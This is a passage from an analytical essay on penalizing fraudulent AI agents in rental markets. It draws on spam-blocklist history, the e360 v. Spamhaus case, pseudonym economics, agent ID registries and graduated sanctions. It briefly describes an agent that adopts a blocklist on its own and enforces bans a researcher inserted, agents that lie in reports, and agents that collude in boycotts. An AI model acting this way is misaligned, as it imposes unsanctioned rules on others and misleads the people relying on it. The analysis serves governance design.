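Blocklists did not drive spammers out of business either. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts spam at nearly half of all email, or an estimated 160 billion messages a day. There might be even more spam without the lists, and filtering has spared people from reading much of it. This history supports refusal as self-defense more than it supports the hope that exclusion will make offenders stop.

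### Five years for three dollars

In 2006, the Chicago email marketing company e360 Insight sued the Spamhaus Project, a British nonprofit that had repeatedly put addresses associated with e360 on its blocklist. Spamhaus (2011) calls e360 a spam sender. e360 claimed that Spamhaus had defamed it and interfered with its existing contracts and future business, according to Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011).

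Spamhaus answered the suit, then withdrew its answer and accepted a default judgment, a ruling against a party that does not defend itself. On September 13, 2006, the court issued an injunction and awarded e360 the full $11,715,000 that its owner had claimed. The district court later recounted in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The* that $9,250,000 of this was for work the company might have won from prospective customers. e360 also asked the judge to consider holding Spamhaus in contempt for disobeying the injunction. In October 2006, he refused for the time being (*e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project*, 2006).

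Spamhaus appealed. In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the default judgment but threw out the award and the injunction. According to FindLaw (2007), the court found that the owner's affidavit alone could not establish the losses with reasonable certainty, and that the injunction was too broad and raised free-speech questions. When the case returned to the lower court, e360 put its damages at $122 million in one exhibit and at $30 million in its final argument (CircleID, 2010). The judge awarded $27,002 and issued no injunction. In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the Seventh Circuit reduced the award to $3.

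The default judgment had settled liability, so no court tried whether Spamhaus was right to list e360, and the outcome does not show that it was. An honest firm with better accounts might recover more. But although e360 won on liability at the start, the courts took five years to settle its damages, and few letting firms could survive an exclusion that long.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

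Email operators have some advantages over tenants' agents. They can test whether a server passes on strangers' mail by sending a message through it, though the test sometimes goes wrong. Tenants' agents have no similar test for whether a landlord is a fraudster. A network that fails the email test can also secure its server and ask to be taken off the blocklist, but the fraudulent letting firm has no comparable fix because it has no honest business to return to.

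People choose which blocklists a mail server uses, but an agent may adopt one by itself. Ash, for example, saved a link to a server "constitution" and later enforced the bans a researcher had added to it. Tenants who don't know their agents follow a list cannot switch to a better one, so the accountability that Post relied on disappears.

Agents could explain refusals better than mail servers do. An agent that refuses a firm because of a list can easily name the list and give the reason for the entry. The firm would then learn of the accusation from the first refusal, rather than having to work out why business had slowed.

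Spammers also tried to escape their listings. According to the Harvard notes, sellers of spam software were evasive, and MAPS blocked them wherever they reappeared. The owner of an AI agent can reappear much faster than those sellers could.

### Coming back under a new name

The original deterrence condition assumed that an excluded firm stays excluded. If the firm can return under a new name at a cost of R, it will do so whenever R is less than the trade it would otherwise lose. Fraud then pays when

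G > p · min(R, δv/(1 − δ)).

In the earlier example, the lost trade was worth 90 and the network learned of half of all frauds. If an excluded agent can re-enter under a new name at a cost of 5, its expected loss from a fraud falls from 45 to about 2.5. Catching every fraud would raise that loss only to 5, so better detection cannot make up for such low re-entry costs.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick found in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that when names are free, a community can keep its members honest by giving newcomers the worse starting terms that Wolitzky describes, and that no other arrangement does much better. In the rental example, suppose a firm under a new name always earns 8 per period instead of 10. Re-entry then costs 5 plus 18 in lost income, and the expected loss rises to 11.5. Raising it back to 45 this way would require newcomers to earn less than 1 per period,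 and few honest firms would then enter the market.

Waiting periods have a similar weakness. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rules for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together. New agents have little voting weight and no right to review others until they have a record. Johnson acknowledges that somebody could create thousands of agents and wait.

Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, and names that each person can obtain only once. A refundable bond would be easier on honest firms than a fee. Suppose a fraudulent firm can collect ten deposits of $1,000 before anyone stops it, and the platform catches half of such frauds. A bond of more than $20,000 would make the fraud unprofitable on average. At 5% interest, an honest firm would lose about $1,000 a year in interest on the bond. A firm with 20 flats could afford this, but a person who lets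 out a spare room might not be able to.

Companies can change their names too, so authorities often penalize the people who run them. Idowu and colleagues describe two Australian waste firms that agreed to raise prices. A court fined the firms and their former chief executives, and banned each executive from managing corporations for five years. Idowu and colleagues think sanctions on AI agents lack an equally clear target, because nobody has settled how much a developer must change an agent before it counts as a new one.

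A rental platform can avoid that question by attaching the penalty to the letting firm and the people who control it, whatever software they use. The platform then has to know whom each agent works for. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a framework for this in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of an AI system would carry an identifier linked to information that others need before they deal with it or when they investigate an incident. An identifier could lead an investigator to the responsible company, but only if somebody has checked that information.

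Agent registries do not always make that check. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, has separate registries for identities, client feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. Anyone can look up an agent's record without relying on a single company. But the standard does not require owners to prove who they are, and each identity is a token they can transfer to someone else. An excluded firm could therefore buy an identity with a good record. If an established name earns 2 more per period than a new one, it is worth up to 18 more to the buyer, and an honest firm that is leaving the market has a reason to sell. Platforms could prevent this by resetting an agent's reputation whenever its owner changes, although a buyer who takes over the whole company might still avoid the reset.

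Mistakes do more harm when identities are permanent. An honest firm that can easily change its name can escape a false accusation by starting again, but not if exclusion follows the firm and its directors from one platform to the next. Innocent members therefore have a greater need for a fair procedure as a market gets better at keeping fraudsters out.

### Starting with small penalties

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom found that communities that had long managed a shared pasture or irrigation system usually began with a mild penalty and raised it for repeated or serious offenses. Such graduated sanctions suit markets where accusers make mistakes, because a mistaken first penalty does little damage. They are less effective against a fraudster who needs only one offense, so a platform also has to secure the money while it decides.

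Ng and Shen tried graduated sanctions in their simulated market. An automatic regulator checked each trader's last five rounds for cheating in more than 40% of trades, cheating the same partner at least three times, low production, and very few completed trades. A flagged trader first got a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally a three-round suspension. Two clean rounds lowered its sanction level.

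Before the trolls arrived, honest traders earned the same with the regulator as without it. In the last 50 rounds, they earned 36 points more with it. A penalty aimed at cheats should have this effect, but each version was run only once. One of the regulator's rules flags any trader that completes fewer than two trades in five rounds. This would be dangerous in a real market, because the regulator could fine an honest firm for being boycotted.

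The complaint court in the same study did much worse, leaving honest traders with about 30% fewer points than they earned with no added mechanism. The adjudicator checked complaints against a public record of trades, so a truthful victim could be fairly sure of winning and gaining 2 points after the filing fee. But Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged agents from filing, and that cheats seldom faced a complaint.

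As with paid punishment, lack of use can't fully explain the poor result, because honest traders were already well behind before any trolls arrived. Still, the regulator could use the same kind of trading record as the court without waiting for a complaint. A rental platform could likewise open a case whenever its payment records show two deposits for one flat in the same month.

Johnson's proposal has a similar ladder of sanctions, from a warning through slower access and loss of privileges to a ban. Many agents remember nothing from one session to the next, so a warning may have no lasting effect on them. Johnson therefore has the system enforce each restriction, and lets agents and their operators look up their standing. At the higher levels, the system also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent, fix the problem and restart it. A silent boycott gives the operator no such notice.

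Johnson also separates faulty agents from hostile ones. A faulty agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but the episode does not count as an offense. If nobody repairs the agent within a time limit, it faces the ordinary sanctions. An honest letting firm might need this protection if a slow database made its agent keep advertising flats for a day after they were let. Johnson's test would probably fail here, because it treats random errors as a sign of a fault and consistent ones as a sign of bad intent, and a slow database produces the same error every time. The firm's records would be better evidence than the pattern of errors.

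The simulation in *Deliberative Curation* does not show whether these sanctions work. In 30 runs of each of two scenarios, with 100 agents, no agent committed enough violations to be sanctioned. Johnson nonetheless reports that 3.3% of honest and faulty agents received serious sanctions in one scenario and 6.8% in the other, with identical figures when the sanctions were switched off. Those percentages cannot describe penalties the system imposed, so they don't measure how often it would punish innocent agents.

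Another of Johnson's results is more useful for appeals. When reviewers could not see one another's votes, 83% of the items they accepted in the milder scenario were good, compared with 74% when they could. Johnson had programmed a tenth of the agents to agree with the most reputable voter, so hiding votes was bound to help somewhat. But it is an easy precaution, and a platform could ask a second reviewer to examine a suspension before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

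### A rental complaint, hour by hour

Suppose two tenants' agents report that two firms are advertising the same flat. One firm has the right to let it and the other has copied the listing. To stop the fraud without punishing the honest firm, a platform could proceed as follows.

| Step | Deadline | What happens | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Minutes | The platform freezes deposits for both listings, for at most 48 hours | Nothing for tenants; the honest firm waits for its money |
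| Notice | 1 hour | The platform sends a named person at each firm the charge and the evidence, without the tenants' names | Almost nothing, but it alerts the fraudster |
| Answer | 24 hours | Each firm can send proof that it may let the flat | Up to a day |
| Human decision | 48 hours | An employee checks identity and payment records, clears one firm and suspends the other | Up to another day, plus staff time |
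| Appeal | 7 days | Someone who took no part in the first decision reviews it | Up to a week for a firm suspended by mistake |

The hold comes before the notice because a fraudster who is warned will try to withdraw the money. At 5% interest, a two-day hold on a $1,000 deposit costs an honest firm about 27 cents. Hiding the listing as well could cost the firm two days' rent, or $167 on a flat that lets for $2,500 a month. The platform should therefore hide a listing only if the firm asks tenants to pay somewhere else, where the platform can't freeze the money.

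Even hiding listings can be worthwhile when most of the accused are innocent. The detector in the earlier example flagged the agents of 198 honest firms and 90 fraudsters. If the platform hid one of each honest firm's flats for two days, those firms would lose at most about $33,000 in total. If each fraudster would otherwise have taken one $1,000 deposit a day, tenants would save $180,000 over the same two days. This balance depends on the hold being short, because permanent exclusion would keep costing the honest firms rent. An employee could clear them by spending half an hour on each of the 288 cases.

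Those cases would take 144 hours of work, or two full days for nine employees. If the platform falls behind, it has to risk either releasing a fraudster's money or keeping an honest firm's. It would be reasonable for a hold to lapse after 48 hours unless an employee records a reason to extend it once. Fraudsters might then flood the platform with false reports so that holds on their money lapse before staff can review them, so staff would need to take the most reliable reporters' cases first.

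A group of tenants' agents without a platform could adopt some of these safeguards. Whoever keeps its blocklist could notify each firm, give every entry an expiry date and, like MAPS, let any one of several keepers remove an entry. Agents would have to check the current entry before each refusal rather than a saved copy, which would add a short delay. The group could not easily supply the human decision, because somebody has to look at the title deeds, and without a platform nobody has that job or the records to compare them with.

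### Who would pay for a mistake

A firm that loses business to a false accusation might sue the owner whose agent made it, the keeper of the list or the platform that acted on the accusation. An owner who told his agent to lie should clearly pay. It is less clear whether an owner should pay for an agent's honest mistake, and Idowu and colleagues warn against penalizing organizations for behavior they did not program. Competing landlords who agree through their agents to boycott a rival could also face claims under competition law.

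In the United States, the keeper of a list might have a defense under Section 230(c)(2), a federal provision that protects decisions to filter objectionable material. According to CircleID, Spamhaus had a viable argument under it but lost the chance to use it because of procedural complications. The provision seems to cover a tool that hides scam advertisements, but it is less clear that it covers a list used to warn agents against renting from a particular firm.

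Legal protection for private enforcers can also go too far. In *Code Breaking*, Lessig criticized a bill that Congressman Howard Berman introduced in July 2002. It would have let copyright holders hack file-sharing systems that they "reasonably believe" were breaking the law, and shielded them from liability. The bill never became law. A similar rule for tenants' agents would permit interference on suspicion alone and leave an innocent firm to bear its own losses.

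e360's claim failed because it could not prove how much business it had lost, and fixed compensation would remove the need for that proof. A platform could promise $83 for each day that it wrongly hides a $2,500 flat, and recover the money from any owner whose agent had knowingly lied. In the example above, it would owe the 198 honest firms about $33,000, or less if it cleared them sooner. An informal network of agents has no fund for such payments, and its list may have no identifiable keeper, just as a sender that SPEWS blocked by mistake could not find an address for its complaint.
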